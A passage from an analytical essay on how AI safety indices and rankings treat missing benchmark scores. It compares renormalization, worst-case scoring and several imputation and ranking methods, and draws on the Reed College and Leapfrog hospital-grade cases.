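| Google DeepMind | 57.70 | 6 | 55.62 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 60.20 | 7 | 54.10 | 5 |
| Mistral | 69.27 | 8 | 64.94 | 8 |

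Alibaba falls from fifth to seventh, though its own score hasn't changed. It is only 0.7 points behind Google DeepMind, so seventh place isn't firm either. But fifth place depended on comparing Alibaba's five tests with everyone else's six.

With this correction, xAI moves ahead of OpenAI, even though both companies have complete results and OpenAI leads by almost 5 points across all six tests. This happens because the common-test comparison leaves out the test in which attackers scored 41.5 against OpenAI's model and 90.1 against xAI's. DeepSeek passes Google DeepMind in the same way. To deal with one missing result, the builder has discarded seven measured ones from the test most relevant to anyone deploying an AI agent.

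Comparing models only on the tests they share also quickly becomes impractical as tables grow. If each result has an independent 10% chance of being missing, a given test has a 43% chance of being complete for all eight companies. For 24 models, the number in the first release of HELM Safety, the chance is about 8%. A single model with no results leaves no shared tests, as would happen if Muse Spark were added to the dashboard comparison. A builder must therefore first decide which models to leave out.

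Discarding tests can also introduce bias. Himmi and colleagues found that researchers who compare language models have mostly handled missing scores by discarding data or ignoring certain tasks. They consider both unsatisfactory because the resulting evaluations can be biased and unreliable. If the tests with missing scores are mostly the hardest ones or those that cover the most dangerous behavior, comparing models on the remaining tests will favor models that are weak on the discarded ones.

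A version that discards less data compares each pair of models on every test that both have taken. Alibaba shares five tests with each of the others, which share six with one another. In the Summer 2026 table, this gives a consistent order: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. OpenAI stays ahead of xAI, and Alibaba still comes seventh.

However, pairwise comparison can fail to produce a ranking when several models are missing scores. If models P and Q share only an honesty test, Q and T only a jailbreak test, and T and P only a calibration test, then P could beat Q, Q could beat T, and T could beat P.

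Another option is to standardize the scores before renormalizing. Saisana and colleagues describe the z-score, which subtracts an indicator's mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. A model's average then shows how it compares with the other models instead of how high its raw scores are. The hidden estimate becomes more reasonable because it places Alibaba about as far from the average on Agent Red Teaming as it is on the other tests. With z-scores, the eight companies rank in the same order as in the pairwise comparison.

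Standardizing changes what the index measures, even for companies without gaps. Scores on Machiavelli run from 52.0 to 66.1, while virology scores run from 42.3 to 100. After standardization both tests have the same spread, so a one-point difference on Machiavelli counts for almost six times as much as one on virology. OpenAI's lead over xAI also nearly disappears. And each company's score now depends on which other companies are in the table, as with min-max normalization. It would be odd to change the scale of a whole index because of one empty cell, but a builder who already had good reasons to standardize also gets better treatment of gaps.

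### When renormalization does little harm

The case for renormalization is mostly practical. The method keeps every available result, and anyone with the table and the weights can check the calculation by hand. The builder also doesn't have to defend an unmeasured score, as they would if they gave the gap the worst possible score or estimated it from other models. Shadow imputation weakens this argument somewhat, since renormalizing implies an estimate for the gap even if the builder doesn't print it. Still, that estimate comes entirely from the model's own measured results, so a developer may accept it more readily than one based on competitors.

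The error formula also shows that the method is safe when the missing weight is small, because even a bad estimate then changes the score very little. In an index with the same layout as the Future of Life Institute's but with fixed, equal weights inside each domain, one indicator in the ten-indicator domain would count for a sixtieth of the total. If a company lacked that indicator and would have scored 30 points below its average on the other nine, renormalization would raise its overall score by only half a point out of 100. On the six-test dashboard, the same 30-point difference moves the score by 5 points.

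The estimate is also good when a model's results are all similar. In the HELM Safety figures that the Future of Life Institute printed in December 2025, GPT-5's five scores lie between 0.97 and 1.00, and deleting any one changes its average by less than 0.005. Grok-4 scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on four of the tests but only 0.40 on HarmBench. Without HarmBench, its average would rise from 0.84 to 0.95, and it would move from last to third among the six companies with scores. An index builder who saw only the other four scores would reasonably have thought that renormalization was safe.

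Similar scores in a model's own row are therefore weak evidence about the missing one. Other models' scores on the missing test are more informative. The builder would have seen from the wide spread in the other five models' HarmBench scores that averaging without the missing score was risky.

Saisana and colleagues accept that a builder may calculate an index without imputing missing data, but they strongly recommend imputation when auditing how robust the results are. A builder who renormalizes can still show the estimate this implies for a missing score. In the dashboard table, the empty cell could read "N/A (counted as 56.32)", with a note that Alibaba's average covers five of the six tests. Readers could then judge whether 56.32 was plausible by comparing it with the other scores in the column.

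## Giving a missing part the lowest score

Renormalization credited Alibaba Cloud with 56.32 on a red-teaming test for which it has no result. A builder who finds that too generous can go to the other extreme and count the missing test as the worst result the scale allows, which is worst-case scoring. On the Center for AI Safety dashboard, where lower is safer, the worst result is 100, and Alibaba's average becomes

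$$\frac{5 \times 56.32 + 100}{6} = 63.60 .$$

Under worst-case scoring, Alibaba drops from fifth place to seventh of eight, between DeepSeek (60.20) and Mistral (69.27). The common-test comparison also ranked it seventh, but it discarded the other seven companies' red-teaming results. Worst-case scoring keeps all 47 measured scores and doesn't change the other companies' averages.

### What the number means

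On a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is safer, every gap counts as zero, so the worst-case score $L$ is the sum of the terms that exist:

$$L = \sum_{j \in O} w_j x_j = (1-W)\,R .$$

Here $R$ is the renormalized score and $1-W$ is coverage. The worst-case score is therefore a model's average on the reported tests multiplied by the share of the index it has results for. For example, Model A's score of 71 without its jailbreak result is $0.75 \times 94.7$. A model that averages 80 with 75% coverage gets 60, the same score as a model that took every test and averaged 60.

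The number makes sense as a measure of demonstrated safety, meaning that the model has shown at least this much. In that role it can't be too high, and it will serve later as one end of a range. It is much worse as an estimate of what the model would have scored with full results. If the model would have averaged $m$ on the missing part, the shortfall is

$$S - L = W\,m ,$$

which grows with $m$. Suppose two models each lack a quarter of the index. One would have scored 90 on that quarter and loses 22.5 points, while the other would have scored 20 and loses 5. The safer model pays more for the same gap.

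According to the two error formulas, worst-case scoring has a smaller error than renormalization only when $m$ is less than half of $R$. Model A meets that condition because its real jailbreak score was 20, but most results on the dashboard don't meet the equivalent condition. Repeating the deletion exercise on the 42 scores of the seven companies with complete Summer 2026 results, and filling each gap with 100, gives an average error of about 8 points, compared with 3.8 for renormalization. Worst-case scoring does better in nine cases, all on Agent Red Teaming or the virology test. The exercise treats every score as equally likely to go missing, but worst-case scoring would do better if developers withheld mainly their worst results.

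The size of the penalty also depends on the test. The eight companies average 19.1 on TextQuests Harm, so counting a missing result there as 100 would add about 13.5 points to a typical company's overall average. A missing virology result would add less than 3, because the companies already average 83.5 on that test. DeepSeek and Mistral scored 100 on virology, so their overall averages would be the same if that result were missing.

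### Why silence should earn nothing

Someone choosing a model to run an agent with access to company email needs evidence that the agent resists attack. If the model has no red-teaming result, that evidence is missing, whatever the reason. A regulator deciding whether to allow a risky use needs similar evidence. Trusting an unsafe model could do far more harm than passing over a safe one, so both have a reason to accept an estimate that errs on the low side.

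The developer can also usually supply a missing result more easily than the reader can, by running the test, paying someone else to run it or giving an evaluator access. A developer that released only model A's refusal result would score 98 under renormalization but 24.5 under worst-case scoring, where each further result could only raise the total.

This argument is strongest when developers control what gets published, so it is weaker for Alibaba, which may have had no say in whether its model took all six dashboard tests.

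### Failures nobody observed

Giving Alibaba's model 100, the worst possible score, on Agent Red Teaming makes a factual claim about how it behaves under attack, but nobody has observed it behaving that way. The worst measured score on the test is Mistral's 90.91. The rule would also give Meta's Muse Spark 100 on all six tests and rank it last, behind Mistral, even though it has no measured scores. Calling the total "demonstrated safety" makes the claim more accurate, but people may still take last place in a ranking to mean most dangerous.

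The rule also penalizes some developers more than others for reasons that have little to do with safety. A small company may not have the staff to answer long questionnaires or the money to run dozens of benchmarks. A new model has had less time to collect results. Because Stanford's HELM leaderboards have stopped adding evaluations, a model released today would get a zero on HELM Safety, and its developer could do nothing about it.

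Disclosure customs also differ between countries. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because regulators there expect different things and companies deal with them through different channels. One of its indicators is whether a company has filed a report under the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary disclosure scheme. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not, and the institute notes beside each entry that the company isn't based in a G7 country. An index that turned those entries into zeros without the note would lower the companies' scores partly because of where they are based.

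### Zeros in AI indices

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes its third edition, in which a company earns credit only by disclosing the information each indicator requires. A company that doesn't say where its training data came from has disclosed nothing about it, so a zero for that item is a correct measurement. In a safety index, the same zero would be an assumption about facts the company hasn't disclosed.

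It is hard to tell whether the transparency index has made companies disclose more. In the 2024 edition, developers released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the mean score then fell by 17 points to 41 in the 2025 edition, although IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. The researchers had made several indicators harder to meet and added four companies they had never scored, so the fall doesn't show that the same companies became more secretive.

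The AI Safety Index also contains a few zeros. In its Summer 2026 table on the quality of whistleblowing policies, the five companies with no policy for reviewers to read get 0 for provisions specific to AI safety. Each of these companies might have no policy or might keep its policy private.

Not answering the Future of Life Institute's survey also counts against a company directly, because one indicator is whether it answered. The institute emailed its 35 questions to the nine companies on April 20, 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer, though xAI had taken part in the previous edition. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, going from an F to an A on this one would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. That is more than the 0.01 by which Z.ai, which answered, beat Alibaba, which didn't. Both received a D for information sharing,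 though the averages behind the letters may differ.

The indirect effect could be larger, since the answers also serve as evidence on whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of models. In the governance and accountability domain, the reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F, while Alibaba, which had dismissed an employee after she reported a sexual assault, got a D-. The domain covers more than retaliation, so the comparison is imperfect, but a company with a documented bad record could evidently still get a higher grade than companies with almost no record.

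Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports Mistral's complaint that the index penalizes open-source efforts like its own. Mistral says that businesses using its models can build in whatever safety controls they need, which an index of developers' own practices may miss. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in the survey at first and that more than half now take part. Scoring may have increased participation, but so may growing public attention to AI safety. xAI stopped answering even though its silence could count against it.

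### Reed College and the U.S. News rankings

U.S. News & World Report ranks American colleges using data it collects mostly through a questionnaire. Reed College, a liberal arts college in Oregon, stopped answering in 1995 because it considered the method flawed, but U.S. News kept ranking it. Reed says it fell from the top ten to the bottom quarter within a year.

Three Reed students, Bailee Cruger, Huaying Qiu and Wenxin Du, later tried to measure the penalty. In *A True Lie about Reed College*, they built statistical models that predict a college's U.S. News score, replacing the publisher's data with federal data wherever they could. For the 2019 ranking, the models predicted a score of 77 for Reed, with a 95% prediction interval of 71 to 82. U.S. News had given it 60. A score of 77 would have ranked Reed 36th instead of 90th, although Lydgate (2019), in *Students Find Glaring Discrepancy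 in US News Rankings*, gives the corrected rank as 38th.

It is less clear how U.S. News sets the penalty. The students cite Reed's website, which reports that a U.S. News director said in 2014 that the guide sets certain statistics for non-responders at one standard deviation below the mean. That would be milder than giving them the lowest score, since about a sixth of colleges would normally do worse. But U.S. News ranked Reed 169th of 173 for financial resources in 2019, while the students calculated that its actual spending per student should have placed it 30th. U.S. News did not need to estimate that spending, because all colleges must report theirs to the federal government.

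The students found no general penalty for refusing to answer. Berea College, another non-responder in the 2009 data, scored about what their models predicted. But two colleges are too few to rule out a penalty, and the 2019 data didn't identify non-responders. Reed College (2017) points to St. John's College, which rose sharply in the ranking after it returned a survey, but U.S. News has always denied retaliating against colleges that refuse.

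Reed didn't return, whatever the penalty was. Just over ten years after it withdrew, its president wrote in a Reed College article that applications had doubled in five years. Most colleges do cooperate, and 92% of those in the 2019 ranking returned the questionnaire. The students' data can't show how many would have returned it without the threat of a lower rank.

### The Leapfrog hospital grades

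The Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit, gives hospitals safety grades from A to F twice a year. It combines government data with a voluntary survey, and in 2024 it changed how it treats hospitals that don't answer the survey. Five Florida hospitals sued. The trial order, part of the file for the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026), describes the method and its effects in unusual detail.

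Leapfrog changed how it scored missing results on four of the 22 measures: electronic prescribing, bar-code checks on medication, specialist staffing in intensive care and hand hygiene. Previously, a hospital that skipped the survey kept its most recent scores for several rounds. On three of the measures, a hospital without a recent score got the average of similar hospitals. Leapfrog concluded that using these averages let non-participants benefit from other hospitals' good results. From fall 2024, a hospital with no score from the previous two rounds got 15, 25, 5 and 15 points out of 100 on the four measures. Each figure was the lowest that any participating hospital had received on that measure, but no participant had received the lowest score on all four.

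A second rule made the low scores count for more. Leapfrog dropped three other survey measures for non-participants and spread their weight over the remaining measures in the same half of the grade, which raised the weight of the four assigned scores from 24% to 31%. In effect, Leapfrog handled one set of gaps by renormalizing and another by assigning near-worst-case scores.

The five hospitals scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures when they last took part, in 2021. The average participant scored 362 in spring 2025. The new rule gave the five hospitals 60. Before the change, three of them had a C and two had a D. Afterwards, all five had a D or an F. Every F in spring 2025 went to a hospital that had declined the survey.

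It is still uncertain whether the rule lowered the five grades. Leapfrog's expert witness dropped the four scores, spread their weight over the remaining measures, and found that the grades stayed poor. The hospitals' expert filled in average scores for all seven missing survey measures and got better grades. The judge thought neither calculation settled the question. Leapfrog Group also says that more than 400 hospitals declined the survey in spring 2025 and earned better grades than these five.

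In March 2026, Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled that the grades were unfair and deceptive under Florida's consumer protection law. He accepted that filling gaps with estimates can be sound in general. His objections were to this particular rule and the way Leapfrog presented it:

- Leapfrog had done no analysis showing that hospitals that declined the survey were less safe. Its chief executive put the work of answering at two weeks of staff time, which gave hospitals another reason to decline.
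- Leapfrog's website said that the grade reflected safety and not whether a hospital completed the survey. A witness needed 23 clicks to reach the footnote about assigned scores, and about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the methodology document.
- Internal messages showed that Leapfrog wanted to push hospitals into taking part. One expert adviser had written that if it meant to penalize them, it should do so "in a clear and unmistakable manner".

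The judge ordered Leapfrog to withdraw the five hospitals' grades, stop grading them with any similar method, and report the ruling to the organizations that had paid for its data. He also wrote that even a plain zero would wrongly suggest poor performance, so better labeling might not have satisfied him.

Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, disputes much of this. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals* reports her saying that witnesses had described such assigned scores as common practice among raters. She warned that the ruling could let businesses sue over any bad rating. In June, the judge refused to change his decision, according to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026), and the Leapfrog Group (2026) filed its opening brief in the federal appeals court on September 10. Florida's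 attorney general brought a separate suit on November 24. *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over 'bogus' hospital grades* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the suit accuses Leapfrog of passing off unvetted penalties as grades backed by experts.

The ruling comes from a trial court, interprets one state's law and is still under appeal, so it doesn't settle what an AI index may do. The judge treated hospitals as consumers partly because they can pay Leapfrog to use its marketing materials, so an index that sells nothing to the companies it ranks might be safer. But an AI index that gave untested models low scores and presented the total as measured safety would be open to the same criticism. A builder who uses worst-case scoring should show the assumed value and the reason for it next to the rank.

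Participation rose from 73% to 79% of hospitals under the penalty, but it may have been rising already, since it was 64% in 2023. The judge took the increase as a sign that the pressure had worked, but found no evidence that it had made hospitals safer.

After the ruling, Leapfrog stopped grading about 450 non-participating hospitals and instead marked them with a red "Declined to Respond" notice, Twenter reports. *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026) lists 447 hospitals without a grade and 2,366 with one in the fall 2026 release. Only three hospitals in the country got an F.

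A separate grade for missing information is a middle option between a low score and no grade. In sustainability ratings, CDP, a nonprofit that asks companies to report their environmental impact, has used F for companies that fail to provide enough information, while companies that do report score between A and D-. CDP has said that its F is not a judgment of environmental performance. The separate letter lets readers see which companies didn't disclose enough, which is hidden when a rating counts undisclosed items as zeros in a total. But most people learned at school that F means fail, so a label such as "not disclosed" would be harder to misread.

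## Estimating the missing part

Renormalization and worst-case scoring both ignore how other companies did on the missing test. The red-teaming score implied for Alibaba Cloud, 56.32 or 100 depending on the method, would be the same even if every other company had scored 20. Imputation can use the other companies' results to estimate the missing one. Imputation methods range from a plain average to statistical models with dozens of parameters, and each relies on an assumption about how the missing score relates to the known ones.

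### The average on the same test

The simplest estimate is the average of everyone else's scores on that test. The seven measured red-teaming scores average 71.67 (lower is safer), which gives Alibaba an overall score of

$$\frac{5 \times 56.32 + 71.67}{6} = 58.88$$

and sixth place, between Google DeepMind (57.70) and DeepSeek (60.20). Alibaba no longer gains from skipping a hard test, because a harder test produces a worse estimate.

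This assumes that Alibaba is average at resisting attacks, which its other results make doubtful. On the five shared tests it averages 56.32 and the other seven companies average 48.38, so it trails them by about 7.9 points. Adding that margin to the test average gives

$$71.67 + (56.32 - 48.38) = 79.61 .$$

Alibaba's overall score is then 60.20, level with DeepSeek. This estimate assumes that a company that trails by 8 points elsewhere also trails by 8 points on the missing dimension.

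A builder can also average over similar cases only. Domínguez-Torreiro gives the example of the Cultural and Creative Cities Monitor 2019, which had 1,064 missing values. For survey answers about trust and foreigners, its builders used the average of other cities in the same country, which filled 37% of the gaps. The same approach would give Alibaba the average red-teaming score of the two other Chinese developers, 83.35, and drop it to seventh. But it's hard to see why a company's home country should predict how well its agents resist attack.

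Filling many gaps in a column with its average also makes the scores look less spread out than they are and distorts the column's correlations with other tests. The effect is small when one score in eight is missing, but a builder who standardizes the scores or sets weights from their correlations should calculate the spread and correlations before filling any gaps.

### Nearest neighbors

The nearest-neighbor method estimates a model's missing score from the scores of the models most like it. The builder measures how far apart two models are on the tests both have taken, for instance by adding up the absolute differences between their scores, and then averages the $k$ closest models' scores on the missing test.

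Alibaba's closest neighbors on the five shared tests are DeepSeek (30.1 points away), Google DeepMind (37.3), Z.ai (39.9) and Mistral (43.1). With $k = 3$, the estimate is 78.23 and Alibaba ranks sixth with 59.97. Alibaba ranks seventh with $k = 1$, where the estimate is DeepSeek's 90.90, and with $k = 4$, where it is 81.40.

Domínguez-Torreiro recommends keeping $k$ low, at around 3, so that the donors are close. The method is easy to explain because it uses actual scores, and it doesn't require any particular mathematical relationship between tests. He suggests it for poorly correlated data. It still assumes that models with similar scores on the visible tests would also score similarly on the missing one, and a table of eight companies may not contain a close match. Tests with a wide spread also dominate the distances. For example, virology accounts for 57 of the 124.5 points between Alibaba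 and Anthropic.

### Regression and expectation-maximization

Regression predicts the missing score from a test that tends to rise and fall with it. The usual measure of this tendency is the correlation coefficient $r$, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Across the seven companies, red teaming correlates most strongly with exam miscalibration ($r = 0.69$) and with MASK, the test of lying under pressure ($r = 0.68$). The other correlations are 0.43 for Machiavelli, 0.30 for virology and −0.35 for TextQuests Harm.

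Alibaba scored 66.3 on exam miscalibration, where the other seven average 51.27. The fitted line rises by 0.888 red-teaming points for each point of miscalibration, so the prediction is

$$71.67 + 0.888 \times (66.3 - 51.27) \approx 85.0$$

and Alibaba comes seventh with 61.10. Predicting from MASK gives 75.15 and sixth place. The two predictors have almost the same correlation with red teaming and disagree by 10 points. Using all five tests at once wouldn't settle it, because that regression has six coefficients and only seven companies to fit them to. It would match the known scores almost perfectly whether or not the relationships were real.

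Ordinary regression is also awkward to use when the predictors have gaps too. Expectation-maximization (EM) handles this by starting with a rough guess of each test's average and spread and the correlations between tests, then alternating between two steps. The expectation step calculates the expected value of each missing score from the model's other scores and the current guess. The maximization step re-estimates the averages, spreads and correlations as if the table were complete. EM repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. For the six dashboard tests, it has to estimate 27 quantities (six averages, six spreads and 15 correlations) from 47 scores.

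Expectation-maximization (EM) can return impossible values. Domínguez-Torreiro applies it to part of the 2019 Global Talent Competitiveness Index, where 13 of 25 countries lack one indicator. Eight of the 13 estimates are below zero on a scale from 0 to 100, the lowest at about −26. He suggests capping such values, or deleting them and filling those cells by nearest-neighbor imputation.

He also says that EM can't predict well unless the indicators correlate at around 0.6. Even that is not a very strong relationship. If scores on the missing test have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the typical error of a prediction from one other test is

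$$\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2} .$$

At a correlation of $r = 0.6$, the typical prediction error is $0.8\sigma$, only a fifth smaller than the error from using the plain test average. At $r = 0.3$, it is about 5% smaller. Combining several predictors can reduce the error further if there are enough models to fit them.

### Whether safety tests correlate well enough

Two of the five correlations in the dashboard table are above 0.6, but seven companies are too few to make them reliable. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.14 to 0.95. Leaving out Anthropic lowers that correlation to 0.52, and leaving out xAI raises it to 0.86.

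*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly misleading correlation between two benchmarks for AI agents. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of agents' actions are unsafe, and AgentHarm tests whether the model itself carries out harmful tasks. Across seven models, the ability to recognize harmless records on R-Judge had a rank correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

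The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. The exception was AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, which correlated at 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge, though the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests. If an index lacks one of them, its developers could perhaps estimate the missing scores from the other.

A score on one benchmark may not predict a missing score on another, even when both belong to the same dimension. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept they are supposed to measure. Capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models consistently, but within refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, correlations between benchmarks were often close to zero or negative. A benchmark's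 scoring method predicted its correlations better than its concept did, and benchmarks that use a language model as judge tended to agree with one another. BBQ accuracy, a measure of bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

This is a problem for the standard advice to run EM and nearest neighbors separately within each dimension. A reasoning test may predict a missing BBQ score better than anything in the bias dimension does. Refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) are an even clearer case, because models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. A builder who averaged the two under a heading like "refusal behavior" and renormalized would replace a missing score on one with the score on the other, which tends to be high when the missing score would be low.

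Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring alone. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five harm benchmarks that draw on AI companies' usage policies and scored every benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scorer. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked 97% of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. Changing the scorer shifted the results more than changing the prompts, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because it covers 13 models. Rankings were fairly stable for the safest and least safe models. Models in the middle moved most, including one that ranged across nine rank positions, and Alibaba's gap is in the middle of its table.

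The Future of Life Institute explains that the dashboard's six tests matter partly because they have a low correlation with general capability, which keeps developers from passing off smarter models as safer ones. That low correlation also makes a missing score hard to predict from general capability scores, even though those are much easier to find than safety scores.

### Checking the estimates on known scores

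The dashboard table allows a small test of these methods. The test hides each of the seven known red-teaming scores in turn, estimates it from the rest, and measures how far off each method typically is.

| Method | Estimate for Alibaba's red-teaming score | Alibaba's overall score | Rank | Average error on the seven known scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalization | 56.32 | 56.32 | 5 | 23.6 |
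| Test average | 71.67 | 58.88 | 6 | 20.3 |
| Regression on MASK | 75.15 | 59.46 | 6 | 18.1 |
| Three nearest neighbors | 78.23 | 59.97 | 6 | 23.0 |
| Test average plus own margin | 79.61 | 60.20 | level with DeepSeek | 15.6 |
| Regression on exam miscalibration | 85.01 | 61.10 | 7 | 16.4 |
| Worst-case scoring | 100.00 | 63.60 | 7 | 28.3 |

Adding the company's own margin gives the most accurate estimates here and is simple enough to do by hand, but it still misses by 15.6 points on average. An error of that size moves an overall score by 2.6 points, slightly more than the gap between Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The largest error is for xAI, which does well on most of the other tests. The method predicts a red-teaming score of 57 for xAI, but the actual score is 90.1.

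Seven cases are too few to show which method is best, and the comparison unfairly favors the regressions because they use the two tests that correlate best with red teaming in this same table. Nearest neighbors barely improves on renormalization, perhaps because there are so few companies to compare with. Every method that uses other companies' red-teaming scores puts Alibaba behind Google DeepMind, so its printed fifth place looks too high, but these estimates aren't enough to tell whether it should be sixth or seventh.

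### Multiple imputation

Once a missing score has been filled in, later calculations use it as if it had been measured. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling the table many times. Each copy keeps the measured scores and draws the missing ones at random from values that are plausible under the statistical model. The builder calculates the index for every copy and averages the results, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain they are. Domínguez-Torreiro mentions Amelia II, a free program that combines EM with repeated resampling of the data.

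The method shows more of the uncertainty, but its central estimate is no better than the model behind it. If the builder draws Alibaba's score from the regression on exam miscalibration, the draws scatter around 85 with a standard deviation of at least 17 points. Roughly a fifth of them would exceed 100, the worst possible score, and the builder would have to cap them.

### Ranking systems without filling in scores

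Himmi and colleagues introduced the problem of ranking language systems with missing scores in 2023. Their method fills in places in the ranking instead of scores. For each test, it considers every complete ranking that is consistent with the known results. If system P beat Q and nobody tested T, then T could come first, second or third. T beats P in one of these three rankings and Q in two of them. In general, with $n$ tested systems, an untested one beats the system in place $k$ with probability

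$$\frac{k}{n+1} .$$

The method adds up each system's wins over the others across the tests, counting these probabilities as fractions of a win, and ranks the systems by their totals. This is a Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they finish ahead of.

A system gets $n/2$ wins on a test it hasn't taken, the same number as a system in the middle of the ranking. This is similar to filling the gap with the test average, and it also overrates a system that usually ranks near the bottom.

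In the dashboard table, Alibaba gets 3.5 wins for red teaming and comes sixth with 17 in total. OpenAI also overtakes Anthropic, and Google DeepMind overtakes Z.ai, and both changes would happen even if Alibaba weren't in the table. Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so Anthropic's lead of almost 42 points over OpenAI on virology counts for two places, the same as Alibaba's 2.3-point advantage over Mistral on TextQuests Harm. Ignoring those gaps may be reasonable when tests have incompatible scales. In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, Himmi and colleagues multiplied the scores of one task by a growing factor, which increasingly disrupted rankings by average score but left their own rankings unchanged.

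They also tested the method on real language benchmarks by deleting scores at random and comparing the new ranking with the original. They measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. When between 5% and 40% of scores were missing, their method scored more than 10 points higher on this measure than averaging the available scores did. The two methods often produced different rankings, with a tau between them of only 0.17 to 0.36 depending on the benchmark. A ranking that changes less when scores are missing isn't necessarily a better measure of quality, and random deletion doesn't test what happens when developers hide their worst results.

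The paper provides a confidence interval for judging whether one system really beats another. With six tests and an error level of 10%, the formula gives a margin of about 0.44 on either side of the share of tests won. A system would then have to win all six tests to establish that it is better. OpenAI's wins over last-placed Mistral on five of the six dashboard tests wouldn't be enough.

Later work has tried to predict the scores themselves. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests MatrixFormer, a general-purpose model for filling in incomplete tables, on four collections of AI benchmark results. MatrixFormer predicts a new AI model's remaining scores from a few known ones and the results of other models, without further training.

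### Placing models on one scale

Item response theory is a long-standing method in educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so a student who took a harder exam isn't at a disadvantage. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) applied the method to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. It had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about 19%, and renormalization would be almost meaningless with so many missing.

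Their work underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}} .$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on the flatter benchmark and from 25% to 72% on the steeper one.

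The fitting procedure uses only the known scores and finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best reproduce them. Two models that share no tests can still be placed on the same scale if both share tests with other models. To estimate a missing score, the builder puts the fitted values into the formula. Adding Alibaba's margin to the test average was a straight-line version of this, with one number for the company and one for the test. The current index covers 41 benchmarks and gives each model a 90% credible interval, a range with a 90% probability of containing the model's capability if the statistical model is right.

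The main assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say this is false and assume it for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well for capability. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Some developers' models consistently depart from the fit. For example, Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

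Safety seems much less suited to a single scale than capability does. Desai and colleagues tested whether one shared ability could predict models' answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate abilities could. Using separate abilities improved predictions nearly three times as much for benchmarks of the same safety concept as for benchmarks of the same capability concept. The improvement was largest for pairs of refusal and over-refusal tests, since no single ability can explain scores that move in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues looked for common factors behind their agent-safety scores and found none that met the usual statistical standard, though 18 models is a small sample for that analysis. In the dashboard table, xAI has by far the best score on TextQuests Harm and one of the worst on red teaming, so a single safety number would badly misrepresent at least one of those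 results.

An index builder can add more scales. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives every test-taker four abilities, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. But doing this for eight companies would mean estimating 32 numbers from the dashboard's 47 scores, plus any numbers that describe the tests themselves. Latent-ability models make sense for a safety index with dozens of models and a lot of overlap between tests, but with a table as small as the dashboard's, they would mostly make a guess look more rigorous than it is.

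### Changing the rule to fix one result

Suppose an index ranks a developer's larger model below its smaller one, although the larger model scored higher on most of the tests given to both. The index's builder traces this to missing scores on other tests and adopts a method of estimating them to correct the ranking.

A new rule for filling in missing scores applies to every model with a gap, so it may reorder models whose places nobody had questioned. It's worth recalculating every rank before announcing the rule. Comparing neighbors in the ranking on the tests they share is an easy way to find odd changes in order.

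### Results that developers withhold

All of these methods learn from reported scores, so they go wrong if the missing ones are different. Let $x$ be the score on the test in question and $z$ a model's scores on the other tests. What matters is the difference

$$\delta = E[x \mid z, \text{missing}] - E[x \mid z, \text{reported}] ,$$

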